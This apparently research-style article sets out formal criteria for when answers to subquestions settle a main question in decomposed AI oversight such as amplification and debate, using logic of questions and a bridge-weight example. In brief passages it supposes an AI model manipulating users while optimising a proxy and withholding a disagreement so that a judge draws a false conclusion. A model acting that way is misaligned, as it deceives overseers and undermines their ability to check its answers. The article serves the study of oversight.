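# When do answers to subquestions settle the main question? Formal criteria for decomposed oversight

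## What does it mean to oversee an answer by splitting the question?

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably judge unaided. In several of its best-known proposals, a person judges the answers to smaller questions and uses those judgments to decide whether the answer to a hard question is right. Researchers at OpenAI published the two standard forms, amplification and debate, in 2018, and the non-profit Ought pursued a closely related approach called factored cognition. All of these approaches depend on an easily missed condition, which is that the answers to the smaller questions must settle the original one.

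### Why people need the help

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, rank tasks by how much a person can contribute to training. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognise when a machine does well at others they cannot do themselves, such as making a robot with unfamiliar controls do a backflip. A person can contribute less still when an answer's flaws are too subtle for them to find, even with an explanation. A second system could point out the flaws, but its objections may also be flawed, and so may the replies to them.

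*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes some tasks as "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy and securing a large computer network. The usual fallback is a proxy that people can measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system that optimises the proxy hard enough may learn to manipulate the users. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that training a system on human approval tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones that reviewers miss.

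*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) shows how weak judges are now. It tested people and models on 3,957 safety-relevant items, which involved checking facts, spotting deception and noticing when an AI agent's plan is unsafe. Panels of three paid raters were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. The researchers picked tasks on which models still do badly, so these figures don't show how people and models compare in general. On 12.7% of the items the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so human judgement could still add something if someone could work out where to apply it.

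### Splitting the question

Suppose someone must decide whether a 40-tonne truck may cross a certain bridge. They cannot assess a bridge, but they can read records, so they split the question into two: was the bridge's original rating 44 tonnes or 30, and has the authority since cut it by 10 tonnes? If the rating was 44 and has not been cut, the truck may cross. If it was 44 and has been cut, the limit is now 34 and the truck may not cross. If it was 30, the limit is now either 30 or 20, and the truck may not cross in either case. Looking up a weight limit doesn't require a superhuman system, but this example is small enough to check every case by hand.

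The truck question is the *main question*, and the two smaller ones are *subquestions*. Their answers are *subanswers*, and the set of subquestions is a *decomposition*. A subquestion may itself need splitting. For example, the question of whether the rating has come down might become one question for each inspection report. Repeated splitting produces a *tree*, and its *leaves* are the subquestions that the *judge* assesses directly. The judge is a limited but trusted person, or a model standing in for one. A tree's *width* q is the number of subquestions at each step, and its *depth* d is the number of steps from the main question to a leaf. A tree that splits evenly has q^d leaves. The tree for the truck question has two leaves, while a tree of width 10 and depth 6 has a million, too many for any judge to read.

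The example also rests on assumptions that none of the questions cover: that the truck weighs 40 tonnes, that a truck may cross exactly when its weight does not exceed the current rating, and that the only possible change to the rating is the 10-tonne cut. Such assumptions make up the *background knowledge* K.

To oversee an answer this way, someone chooses the subquestions, someone answers them, and someone or something combines the subanswers. For the bridge, the last step needs no judgement, only an *aggregation rule*: subtract the cut, if there was one, from the original rating and compare the result with 40. Often, though, combining the subanswers does take judgement. Christiano and colleagues compare two designs for a city's transit system, using subquestions about usefulness, cost and risk. A person who has all the subanswers must still decide how much extra cost a more reliable service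 is worth, which they can't simply look up.

### Who does which job

In *amplification*, a person chooses the subquestions, copies of a model answer them, and the person combines the results. The model then trains to give the combined answer directly, and the improved model supplies the copies for the next round. At first the model's subanswers are noise, so the person can handle only questions that need no help. The model learns to answer those, which makes slightly harder questions answerable, and so on. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines the answers. The decomposition is used only during training. The finished model answers the main question directly and need not reason through the same subquestions.

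In *debate*, two AI systems each answer the main question and take turns making short statements, and then a judge picks the winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting the primes up to some large x. Alice states a total for the whole range and a count for its lower half, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts is false, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half he picks until one number is left, which the judge tests for primality. For a range of about a million numbers, this takes twenty halvings, and the judge does only a little arithmetic besides that one test.

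The two protocols therefore deal with the size of the tree differently. Amplification tries to train a model that behaves as though someone had worked through the whole tree. Debate lets an opponent choose a single path, on the assumption that the opponent will pick the weakest point. Debate also divides the work differently, with Alice proposing both the split and the subanswers, and Bob deciding which subanswers the judge sees. Having an opponent seems to make judges more accurate. In *consultancy*, which is the same set-up without an opponent, experiments that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews found judges less accurate than in debate when the lone model had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

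Shi and colleagues tried another division of labour, in which the model does nearly everything. It splits the task, answers each subtask several times, and measures its confidence by how much its answers agree. When confidence is high, it fills in the answer as an editable suggestion; the remaining subtasks go to a person. The model then combines the results or splits further, and the person reviews the outcome. Overall human accuracy went up slightly with this help, from 62.5% to 64.5%. But human accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that the comparison model, Google's Gemini, got wrong when working alone, and those are the questions where an overseer is worth having. On one dataset the model had pre-filled 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. The comparison is observational, and on two of the datasets the assisting model lacked the web search that the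 comparison model had, so splitting itself may not have caused the drop. The result does suggest that it matters who does which job, and *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) still lists that choice among the open questions.

### Where the idea was first tried

Ought explains its *Factored Cognition* project with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes and a computer, which is enough to answer a question that needs a bit of research, but not one about a field of physics you have never heard of. Now suppose you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who each have fifteen minutes of subjective time but run so fast that they reply immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification of you. If each copy can also delegate to 100 copies, the team becomes a tree with more levels. Ought wanted to know which problems such a team could solve if each member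 saw only a small piece, mostly without context.

Christiano and colleagues ran the first training experiments on amplification, which are instructive mainly for what they assumed. All five tasks were algorithmic. In one, the model was given a permutation σ of 64 items, a rule that sends each item to another, and had to say where an item x ends up after k applications of the rule. The problem of finding σ¹⁰(x) splits into two subquestions. The first is the value of σ⁵(x). If the answer is y, the second is the value of σ⁵(y), which is also the answer to the main question. The questions at the bottom of the tree are about a single application of σ, and the experimenters' program answered these correctly every time.

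A hand-written program took the person's place in all five tasks. The models learned the tasks in almost as few training steps as models trained on the true answers, but used about twice the computation per question. They also needed far less outside guidance, with between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposing program for each task, compared with tens of millions of worked examples in ordinary training. This is good evidence that the training loop can be stable and efficient, but it doesn't show whether people can find good decompositions, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. Algebra guarantees that two correct subanswers yield a correct main answer in the permutation task, but there is no comparable guarantee for the transit system.

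They also set a lower bar for a decomposition than an overseer would. On their account, amplification needs only subanswers that help *at all*, because a combined system that does slightly better than a single copy is already worth imitating. That standard is sensible for a training signal, but a person who has to vouch for a particular answer needs more, since subanswers can make a correct answer to the truck question more likely without settling it.

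In a more realistic trial in 2021, Wu and colleagues used decomposition to summarise whole books with a version of GPT-3 that could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) proposes checking AI summaries of thousands of citizens' opinions in the same way, by splitting the task until a person can reliably oversee each piece.

### Two ways for a tree to fail

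Suppose the truck crosses when it should not have. One possible reason is a wrong subanswer. The register gave the original rating as 30 tonnes, somebody misread it as 44, and the aggregation rule, applied correctly to the wrong number, permitted the crossing. Checking the subanswers more carefully would have caught this.

The main answer can also be wrong when every subanswer is right. Suppose the person asked only about the original rating. The answer, 44 tonnes, is correct, and 44 is more than 40, so the person concludes that the truck can cross. But the authority had cut the rating to 34. Checking the subanswers wouldn't reveal the error, because it lies in the step from the subanswers to the main answer. A bad aggregation rule can cause the same error, as when the person gets correct answers to both subquestions but doesn't subtract the 10 tonnes. A decomposition is called *sufficient*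 when its correct subanswers, together with the background knowledge, leave only one possible answer to the main question. The pair of bridge questions is sufficient, but the question about the original rating is not sufficient on its own.

Human judges do miss gaps of this kind. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had experts build small trees of claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews, some supporting true claims and some supporting false ones. Participants then rated single steps without seeing the rest of the tree. Some judged whether quotations from the review supported a subclaim. Others assumed that all the subclaims were true and judged how likely the main claim was, which isolates the second failure. Ought accepted a main claim only if every step in its tree passed.

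One main claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's *political statement* had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that he stressed the film's politics, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. Even if all the subclaims were true, the main claim would not follow, because he could have been glad for another reason. In fact, he was glad because of the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges accepted the inference anyway. The opposing expert could not point out the gap, because the rules allowed rebuttals only as quotations from the review, and no quotation could show that the main claim didn't follow from the subclaims.

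This mistake recurred. Under the settings that Ought used for its close reading of the errors, 9 of 49 trees ended with a false claim being accepted. In 8 of those 9, the judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing, sometimes for a subclaim and sometimes for the main claim. The kind of mistake is clear enough, although the count depends heavily on how the judges' ratings are pooled. Settings fitted after the fact let through only one false claim but rejected more than half of the true ones.

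Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar statistical failure. For example, ten research papers might each give honest evidence that a new model is safe, but all rest on the same assumption. If someone adds up the evidence as though the papers were independent, the combined conclusion can be badly overconfident even if no single paper is wrong.

The following sections focus on the second failure, in which the subanswers are correct but don't establish the main answer, and show how it interacts with the first. In practice, reducing one failure tends to increase the other. The obvious way to make the subanswers sufficient is to ask more subquestions, but each added subquestion is another that somebody can answer incorrectly.

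## When do the answers to subquestions logically settle the main question?

Logicians who study questions had an exact definition of sufficiency decades before anyone proposed splitting questions to oversee AI systems. They define it using *possible worlds*. A possible world is one complete way that things might be, but it only has to cover the relevant facts. In the bridge example, a world specifies the original rating, whether the authority has cut it, and whether the truck may cross.

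### Questions as divisions of the possible worlds

Groenendijk and Stokhof (1990), in *Partitioning Logical Space*, treat a question as a *partition* of the worlds, a division into non-empty, non-overlapping cells that together include every world. Two worlds are in the same cell if the question has the same complete answer in both. A yes/no question has two cells. "Who walks in the garden?" has a cell for every possible set of walkers, from nobody to everybody, so with n people it has 2ⁿ cells. A question whose answer is the same in every world has only one cell, and nobody learns anything from asking it. At the other extreme, "What is the world like?" gives each world its own cell.

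On the partition theory, as *Question meaning = resolution conditions* summarises it, two worlds are equivalent with respect to a question, and so share a cell, when it has the same true complete answer in both. Asking several questions at once gives a finer partition, because two worlds then share a cell only if every question has the same answer in both. Groenendijk and Stokhof point out that combining yes/no questions in this way can produce any question that has more than one cell. Every main question therefore has some sufficient set of yes/no subquestions, though the set may be very large and the judge may be unable to answer any of them. Since n yes/no subquestions distinguish at most 2ⁿ cases, a main question with a thousand possible answers needs at least ten.

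### The condition

Let K stand for the set of worlds that the background knowledge leaves open. Take subquestions Q₁, …, Qₙ and a main question Q. Write w ≈ᵢ v when the worlds w and v agree on Qᵢ, and w ≈ v when they agree on Q. The subquestions are sufficient relative to K when

for all w and v in K: if w ≈₁ v and … and w ≈ₙ v, then w ≈ v.

So a decomposition fails if K contains any pair of worlds with the same subanswers but different main answers. If there is no such pair, the subquestions entail the main question, in the terminology of Shan and ten Cate's *The Partition Semantics of Questions, Syntactically*. They write this relation as ?Φ ⊨χ ?ψ, where ?Φ is the set of subquestions, ?ψ is the main question, and χ is a sentence stating the background knowledge. In their example, everybody knows that exactly the invited people are going to a party. "Who got invited?" and "Who is going?"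 entail each other given that knowledge, but neither entails the other without it.

The bridge has four worlds, because the background knowledge allows two original ratings and either a 10-tonne cut or none.

| World | Original rating | Cut by 10 tonnes? | Current rating | May the 40-tonne truck cross? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | no | 44 | yes |
| 2 | 44 | yes | 34 | no |
| 3 | 30 | no | 30 | no |
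| 4 | 30 | yes | 20 | no |

Only world 1 permits the crossing, so a sufficient decomposition has to separate world 1 from each of the other three, but need not separate those three from one another. The question about the original rating separates world 1 from worlds 3 and 4, but not from world 2. The question about the cut separates world 1 from worlds 2 and 4, but not from world 3. Together the two questions make all three separations. Someone who asks only about the rating and learns that it was 44 cannot tell world 1 from world 2.

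A decomposition can meet this condition and still be useless, for example by just repeating the main question as a subquestion. The next section covers what else a good decomposition needs, including a stricter relation called erotetic implication.

### The aggregation rule, in the subquestions' own terms

The definition compares worlds, and nobody can list all the worlds for a serious question. Shan and ten Cate prove an equivalent condition that uses only sentences. They call a formula a *development* of a question if it is built from the question's own formulas with "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". It may also include statements that two known things are identical. Given χ, a set of questions settles whether ψ is true if and only if ψ is equivalent to a development of those questions. The "if" direction holds because a complete answer to the questions fixes the truth of anything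 built from them.

For the bridge, let r be "the original rating was 44", c "the authority has cut it", and m "the truck may cross". Given the background knowledge, m is equivalent to "r and not c". This is the aggregation rule from the first section, written without mentioning trucks or crossing. If the only subquestion is about the rating, every formula we can build from it is equivalent to r, "not r", a formula that is always true, or one that is always false. None of these matches m. In world 2, for instance, r is true and m is false. So no aggregation rule would have worked for the person who asked only about the rating.

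The proof makes a second copy of the vocabulary, marked with primes, to describe a second world. Sufficiency then becomes an ordinary inference to m ↔ m′ from the background knowledge for both copies, together with r ↔ r′ and c ↔ c′. The rest of the proof uses Craig's interpolation theorem. Whenever one formula follows from another, the theorem guarantees an intermediate formula that follows from the first, implies the second, and uses only the vocabulary they share. Shan and ten Cate rearrange the inference so that the shared vocabulary is just that of the subquestions, and the intermediate formula is then the rule. Ten Cate and Shan's companion paper, *Question Answering*, uses the same translation to build a question-answering algorithm on top of a theorem prover.

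A name can appear in a development only if people know what it refers to, so "John is going" answers "Who is going?" only for someone who knows who John is. Shan and ten Cate contrast this with "The owner of US passport 126392058 left", which usually doesn't help as a reply to "Who left?". Subanswers can fail in the same way. "The original rating is the figure in the design file" may be true and on topic, but a judge who hasn't seen the file still won't know whether the figure is 44 or 30.

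The theorem guarantees that a correct rule exists, which is weaker than saying that the person combining the subanswers has found it.

### Sufficiency as entailment

*Inquisitive Logic* (Ciardelli, 2022) presents a more recent approach, *inquisitive logic*, as a theory of consequence and inference for questions. In ordinary logic, premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. This definition doesn't obviously apply to a question such as "What is the capital of Spain?", which is neither true nor false. Ciardelli therefore starts from *information states*. An information state is the set of worlds that some body of information leaves open. It *supports* a statement if the statement is true in all of those worlds, and it supports a question if the information settles the question. Premises entail a conclusion relative to K if every information state within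 K that supports all the premises also supports the conclusion. Both premises and conclusions can be statements or questions.

His running example is the roll of a die, where 1 and 2 count as low, 3 and 4 as middle, and 5 and 6 as high. The questions "Is the outcome even or odd?" and "Is it low, middle or high?" together entail "What is the outcome?", though neither does alone. Each of the six combinations of answers leaves exactly one number. For instance, "even" and "low" leave 2.

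For questions like these, the new definition is equivalent to the comparison of pairs. If two worlds agree on every subquestion, the state containing just those two supports every subquestion. By entailment, it also supports the main question, so the two worlds agree on the main question. Conversely, suppose that worlds that agree on every subquestion also agree on the main question. All the worlds in a state that supports every subquestion agree on the subquestions, so they agree on the main question, and the state supports it too.

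Stating sufficiency as entailment lets people prove it like any other entailment. Ciardelli shows that in propositional logic, a set of questions entails another question exactly when some function maps each combination of subanswers to a main answer that the combination entails. A formal proof of the entailment encodes such a function, so whoever proves that a decomposition is sufficient has also produced a correct aggregation rule, at least in principle.

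Ciardelli motivates this with a problem close to an overseer's. Someone has a target question and a range of viable questions they can ask, and wants to know whether the answers to the viable questions determine the answer to the target. In the board game Guess Who, the target is the identity of the person on the opponent's card, and only yes/no questions are viable. In oversight, the target is the main question, and the viable questions are those the judge can answer.

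The larger gain is that the logic can handle more kinds of question. The partition theory requires each world to lie in exactly one cell, so it covers only questions with one complete answer per world. But many questions that matter in oversight can have several good answers, any one of which would do. Examples are "What is a mistake in this proof?" and "What is one reason that the truck can't cross?". In world 4, the second question has two correct answers, because the original rating was already too low, and the cut would have ruled out the crossing even at the higher rating.

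Comparing worlds in pairs can give the wrong result when a question's answers overlap. Ciardelli imagines a secret two-digit code made from the digits 1, 2 and 3, and the question "What is one digit that occurs in the code?" Suppose we know only that the code is 12, 13 or 23. Any two of these codes share a digit, so for every pair of worlds there is an answer that is right in both. But no digit occurs in all three codes, so we can't answer the question. A test that compared only pairs would wrongly count it as settled. Information states avoid this error because they can contain any number of worlds.

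*Inquisitive first-order logic is neither compact nor recursively axiomatizable* (2026) proves that, in this more general setting, no mechanical procedure can list all the valid entailments once questions can involve "every" and "some". The result doesn't apply to partition questions, because Shan and ten Cate's translation turns them into ordinary logic, but a later section shows that testing sufficiency can be hard even then.

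### Every possible answer, or only the answers given

The condition so far requires every combination of subanswers that K allows to settle the main question. A weaker condition, that the subanswers actually received settle the main question, is often enough in practice. Inquisitive logic treats both as entailments. *Questions and dependency in intuitionistic logic* (2017) explains that a question follows from other questions, given some statements, when those questions completely determine it, and follows from a statement when the statement provides enough information to resolve it. The weaker condition uses statements, such as "the original rating was 30", as premises in place of the subquestions.

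In the bridge example, the question about the original rating is not sufficient, but one of its answers settles whether the truck may cross. If the answer is 30, only worlds 3 and 4 remain. The truck may not cross in either, so the judge doesn't need to ask about the cut. If the answer is 44, worlds 1 and 2 remain and the judge has to ask about the cut. The same is true if the judge starts with the question about the cut. A "yes" settles the matter, because even the higher rating would then be 34, but a "no" leaves worlds 1 and 3, so the judge has to ask about the original rating.

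So a person can refuse the crossing based on one subanswer but needs both to permit it. Anyone arguing that the truck may cross must defend two claims, and an opponent has to refute only one. This asymmetry is common because the main answer is often "yes" only if several conditions all hold.

The two conditions also suit different stages of oversight. Someone can check the stronger one before any subanswers exist, so it can serve as a standard for the decomposition. The weaker one depends on the actual answers, but it lets the judge stop early. A decomposition is sufficient in the strong sense exactly when every combination of subanswers that K allows is sufficient in the weak sense. Reaching a conclusion once is therefore little evidence that the decomposition is sufficient in the strong sense. A person who asks only about ratings and looks up several 30-tonne bridges will be right every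 time, until they reach a bridge rated at 44 tonnes whose limit the authority has lowered.

When the main question has many possible answers, subanswers that don't settle it may still rule some out. Suppose the main question had been "What is the current rating?", with 44, 34, 30 and 20 as the possible answers. An original rating of 44 would have eliminated two of them. Groenendijk and Stokhof call this a partial answer, and they note that a yes/no question has no partial answers short of complete ones. Eliminating one of its two possible answers settles the question, so subanswers that don't settle it can at most make one answer more probable, which this logic does not represent.

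### What K contributes

In the bridge example, whether the subanswers settle the main question depends heavily on the background knowledge. The premise about weight combines two claims, that an overweight truck may not cross and that nothing other than weight restricts crossing. Suppose the judge drops the second claim, because the bridge might be closed for repairs or have a height limit. World 1 now divides into a world where something else bars the truck and a world where nothing does. The subanswers "44" and "not cut" are correct in both worlds, but the main answers differ, so these subanswers no longer establish that the truck may cross. Subanswers showing that the truck is overweight still establish that it may not cross, because that follows from the first claim. They would no longer do so if the judge also dropped the first claim, for instance because the authority sometimes grants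 exemptions.

Adding a premise has the opposite effect, because it can only remove worlds from K. If every pair of worlds in the larger set that agrees on the subquestions also agrees on the main question, the same is true of every pair in the smaller set. Extra premises therefore never destroy sufficiency, and they can create it. In Ciardelli's die example, the answer to the range question does not determine the outcome by itself. It does given the premise that the outcome is prime, because "low" then leaves only 2, "middle" only 3 and "high" only 5.

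This makes sufficiency easy to achieve for anyone who can choose the premises. In the extreme case where K is inconsistent, it contains no worlds, and therefore no pair of worlds that could violate the condition, so every decomposition passes. Ciardelli builds the same principle into his logic, where the empty information state supports every statement and every question. Long lists of premises from different sources can easily be inconsistent without anybody noticing.

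K can also contain the main answer. If the background knowledge already implies that the truck may cross, all the worlds in K agree on the main question, and any subquestion is sufficient, even one about the weather. Groenendijk and Stokhof count Q as a question in a body of information only if the information leaves at least two of its answers open, and they define an answer relative to that information only for questions that meet this condition. An overseer could impose the same condition on the main question. This would exclude premises that imply the main answer outright, but it would still allow the premise that the model is never wrong about bridges. With that premise in K, the main question is still open, since the model might give either answer, but the single subquestion "What does the model say?" is now sufficient. The judge can answer it by reading the screen, so the decomposition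 is logically valid but provides no oversight.

The wording of a subquestion can also add premises. In inquisitive logic, a question presupposes any statement it entails. Ciardelli's example is "In what year did Galileo discover Ganymede?", which entails that Galileo discovered Ganymede. Likewise, "Was the original rating 44 or 30?" presupposes that it was one or the other. If it was 36, the question has no correct answer, and anyone forced to choose will give a wrong one. Anyone who writes out K to check it should include what the subquestions presuppose.

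### When K is false

A decomposition can be sufficient relative to K even if K is false. Suppose K includes the judge's assumption that only weight restricts crossing, but the bridge is closed for resurfacing. Both subanswers are correct, the decomposition is sufficient relative to K, and the aggregation rule is the right one for K, yet the conclusion that the truck may cross is false. This is worse than lacking the premise, because the judge gets a definite answer and no warning instead of seeing that the subanswers leave the question open.

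A false premise can also lead a judge to refuse wrongly. If the authority had cut the rating by only 2 tonnes, the limit would be 42 tonnes and the truck could cross. A judge who assumes every cut is 10 tonnes would calculate a limit of 34 tonnes and refuse.

Groenendijk and Stokhof allow for such cases by defining answers relative to an information set that may be false. A true statement combined with false information can give a false answer, and a false statement can give a true one. In world 2, somebody who misreads the original rating as 30 will refuse the crossing, which is the right decision because the cut has lowered the limit to 34. A correct main answer is therefore poor evidence that the subanswers or the premises were correct, which matters for anyone who hopes to evaluate a decomposition by its results.

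Sometimes the answers to subquestions reveal that K is false. If the judge believes the rating was either 44 or 30 and the register shows 36, no world in K fits the record, and the judge should stop and revise the premises. Such a contradiction appears only if somebody asks a question whose correct answer conflicts with the false premise. Nobody asks such a question in the resurfacing case. The rating was 44 and the authority didn't cut it, and both facts are consistent with the judge's mistaken beliefs.

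### Mathematical questions

When the main question is mathematical, K automatically contains its answer. The number of primes below a million is the same in every possible world, so the question of how many there are has a single cell. By the definition, every decomposition of that question is sufficient, even one with no subquestions. Ten Cate and Shan acknowledge a simpler form of the problem. On the partition theory, if people know who John and Bill are, every question settles whether John is the same person as Bill, even a completely trivial one.

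The trouble comes from treating logically equivalent sentences as interchangeable. Shan and ten Cate illustrate it with two replies to the question "Is John friendly?", namely "John is friendly" and "If 2+2=4 then John is friendly, otherwise it is raining". Both are true in exactly the same worlds, so the theory counts both as answers, although only the first is a normal thing to say. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, because the theory can't describe people who know some facts without knowing everything that follows from them, such as a judge who needs help. Shan and ten Cate suggest that a finer notion of equivalence could replace the logical one without changing the rest of their account, though they don't choose one.

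The prime-counting debate from the first section suggests one way to do this. Let Alice's total and her two half-counts be unknown numbers, and let K contain only the rule that the half-counts add up to the total. Each "world" now assigns a number to each of the three counts. Nearly all of these worlds are mathematically impossible, but the judge cannot rule them out. Relative to this K, the half-counts determine the total, but the answer to the weather question does not. The definition works again because K now contains only the mathematics that the judge can apply, rather than all of mathematics.

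### Whose background knowledge?

The logicians differ on whose knowledge K should be, and none of them had AI systems in mind. Groenendijk and Stokhof use the questioner's information, since they think of answers as filling gaps in it. Shan and ten Cate use the common ground, what the questioner and the answerer both take for granted. Ciardelli lets K be any body of information, whether or not anyone has it.

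In oversight, there is good reason to use the judge's knowledge as K, even though the model usually has more information. Extra premises never destroy sufficiency, so a decomposition that is sufficient given the judge's knowledge is still sufficient when the model's additional information is included. But a decomposition that is sufficient given the model's information may not be sufficient for the judge. For example, if only the model has the information that the bridge has no other restrictions, the same two subquestions are sufficient for the model but not for the judge. The judge could take the missing premise on trust, but then the case for the model's answer would rest partly on an unexamined claim from the model.

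The missing premise can instead become a third subquestion, "Does anything else bar this truck?" There are now eight worlds, because each of the original four comes with or without another restriction. The truck may cross in exactly one of them, where the rating was 44, there has been no cut, and no other restriction applies. The three subquestions are sufficient relative to the weaker background knowledge. But the judge has to assess one more answer, which may be the hardest of the three, because ruling out every other restriction takes more than reading one entry in a register.

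The list of subquestions can also be shorter if the judge already knows some of the answers. Ten Cate and Shan extend their definition to cases where both parties know the answers to certain questions. If everybody knows who was invited to the party, "Everyone invited is going, and vice versa" fully answers "Who is going?". The definition depends only on which questions people can already answer, not on what the answers are. Someone designing subquestions for the bridge could therefore leave out the original rating if the judge is sure to know it, even if the designer doesn't. The question about the cut is sufficient for the rest whether the judge has 44 or 30 in mind.

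Using the judge's knowledge doesn't help if the judge is mistaken. A model might know that the authority's cuts vary in size, while the judge believes they are always 10 tonnes. The model could answer both subquestions correctly and let the judge draw a false conclusion. Common ground is the stricter standard here because it excludes the judge's premise, which the model rejects. The answers "44" and "cut" would not settle the question relative to the common ground, so the judge would know to ask about the size of the cut. But the judge can apply this standard only if somebody discloses the disagreement, and an overseer can't assume the model will.

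K should also exclude whatever the answerer happened to learn while finding a subanswer. In Ciardelli's example, a die's outcome becomes visible all at once, so anyone who learns that it is even also learns whether it is low, middle or high. But the fact that it is even does not determine its range, because 2, 4 and 6 fall in different ranges. Similarly, suppose the register prints every later cut beside the original rating. Whoever looks up the rating then also learns whether the truck may cross, but if they report only "44", the judge is left with worlds 1 and 2. Sufficiency depends on the information in the subanswers that reach the judge, and a person or model that has seen the whole page can easily overestimate how much of it they have passed on.

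## What makes a sufficient set of subquestions useful?

Asking the main question again is always a sufficient decomposition. If the only subquestion is "May the truck cross?", its correct answer settles whether the truck may cross, but a judge who couldn't answer the main question can't answer the subquestion either. A complete description of the world would settle every question, but nobody can supply one. Useful decompositions lie between these two extremes, and logicians have tried to identify them by requiring more than sufficiency.

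Much of this work belongs to *inferential erotetic logic*, which studies inferences whose conclusions are questions ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"). The logician Andrzej Wiśniewski developed it, and his *Erotetic implications* (1994) analysed its central relation. In this logic, a question has at least two *direct answers*, each giving just enough information to answer it. A question is *sound* if at least one of its direct answers is true. For example, "Was the original rating 44 or 30?" is unsound if the rating was 36.

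### Questions that follow from other questions

Wiśniewski (2004), in *Erotetic Search Scenarios, Problem-Solving, and Deduction*, gives the definition. Write dQ for the set of direct answers to Q, and let X be a set of premises. Q *erotetically implies* Q₁ on the basis of X when two conditions hold:

- **Soundness:** for each A in dQ, X ∪ {A} ⊨ dQ₁.
- **Narrowing:** for each B in dQ₁, there is a non-empty proper subset Y of dQ such that X ∪ {B} ⊨ Y.

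Here ⊨ means that if everything on the left is true, at least one sentence on the right is true. The soundness condition therefore guarantees that if Q has a true answer and the premises are true, Q₁ has a true answer too. The narrowing condition requires every possible answer to Q₁ to rule out at least one answer to Q.

The soundness condition is weak by itself. "Is it raining?" always has a true answer, so on that condition alone it would follow from any question. Wiśniewski (2012), in *Varieties of Erotetic Implication*, observes that the logician Nuel Belnap's older notion of entailment between questions amounts to just this condition. The narrowing condition excludes the rain question, because neither "yes" nor "no" rules out any answer to the question about the truck.

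Answering an implied question can still leave the main question open. In Wiśniewski's example, Andrew has left for Paris, London or Moscow. If he left in the morning, he went to Paris or London, and if he left in the evening, he went to Moscow. "Did he leave in the morning or the evening?" meets both conditions. The answer "evening" settles where he went, but "morning" leaves both Paris and London possible.

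This can't happen when the main question is yes/no. A proper subset of two answers contains only one, so any answer to an implied subquestion must settle the main question. Neither bridge question qualifies, since an original rating of 44 leaves both "yes" and "no" open, and so does the absence of a cut. But if the main question is "Is the current rating 44, 34, 30 or 20?", both qualify, because every answer to either one eliminates two of the four ratings. Whether a subquestion counts as useful therefore depends on how many answers the wording of the main question distinguishes, even though the judge does the same work on the subquestion.

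Wiśniewski avoids this problem by adding an intermediate question that nobody has to ask. For the bridge, it would be "What was the original rating, and has the authority cut it?", which has four combined answers. The truck question implies this question because each combined answer settles whether the truck may cross. The intermediate question then implies each of the two simple questions, because any answer to either one narrows the four possibilities to two. The intermediate step is necessary because erotetic implication is not transitive. But this method also readmits irrelevant questions. For example, the truck question implies "May the truck cross, and is it raining?", which implies "Is it raining?"

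*A Cut-Free Sequent Calculus for Defeasible Erotetic Inferences* (Millson, 2018) uses a stricter relation, *regular* erotetic implication, in which every answer to the subquestion must entail an answer to the main question. This relation is transitive, but it requires a single subquestion to settle the main question on its own. For the bridge, that subquestion might be "Is the current rating at least 40 tonnes?", which nearly repeats the main question.

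### Reducing a question to a set

Oversight normally uses several subquestions together, and Wiśniewski has a separate relation for that. Leśniewski and Wiśniewski (2001), in *Reducibility of Questions to Sets of Questions*, trace it to a paper he published in 1993 and also give a version with background premises. On that version, Q is *reducible* to a non-empty set of questions Φ on the basis of X when three conditions hold:

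- **Soundness:** given X, the truth of any direct answer to Q guarantees that every question in Φ has a true direct answer.
- **Efficacy:** every choice of one direct answer to each question in Φ entails, together with X, some direct answer to Q that X alone does not entail.
- **Relative simplicity:** no question in Φ has more direct answers than Q.

The soundness condition prevents subquestions from introducing new assumptions. For example, "Was the original rating 44 or 30?" meets the condition only because the background knowledge K already includes the fact that the rating was one of the two.

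The efficacy condition contains the sufficiency requirement from the previous section, so the pair of bridge questions passes and the rating question alone fails. Wiśniewski has since pointed out that reducibility and question entailment are closely connected. Under the last part of the efficacy condition, no reduction exists if the premises already imply the main answer or contradict one another. The premise that the model is never wrong about bridges is still allowed, because it doesn't imply either answer by itself.

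The relative simplicity condition is meant to make the subquestions easier, and it is the least successful of the three. It allows a subquestion to have as many direct answers as the main question, so every question that the premises leave open is reducible to itself. Requiring fewer answers would be worse, because every question has at least two direct answers and a yes/no question could never be reduced to anything. The condition also excludes helpful subquestions. Suppose a sign beside the bridge gives the current rating, which could be 44, 34, 30 or 20. Reading the sign is the easiest way to decide whether the truck may cross, but "Which figure is on the sign?" has four answers, two more than the main question.

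Leśniewski and Wiśniewski prove that yes/no subquestions are always available for a well-posed question, one whose presuppositions guarantee that it has a true answer but don't determine which answer that is. They list the direct answers, leave out the first, and ask whether each of the others is true. If the replies are all "no", the first answer must be the right one. For the current rating, the subquestions are whether it is 34, whether it is 30 and whether it is 20. For the truck question, the method leaves out "the truck may cross" and asks whether the truck may *not* cross, which is just the main question negated. The result promises little in practice, because a judge who can't decide among candidate answers will rarely find it easier to assess them one at a time.

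Reducibility, unlike erotetic implication, is transitive. If Q reduces to some subquestions and each of those reduces to further ones, Q reduces to all the further ones together. Someone can therefore build a deep tree by checking one step at a time. However, the theorem assumes that every step uses the same premises. If people working on different branches use different premises, the answers to the final subquestions settle Q only relative to all of those premises combined, and a false premise anywhere in the tree can make the answer to Q wrong.

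### Choosing the next question from the last answer

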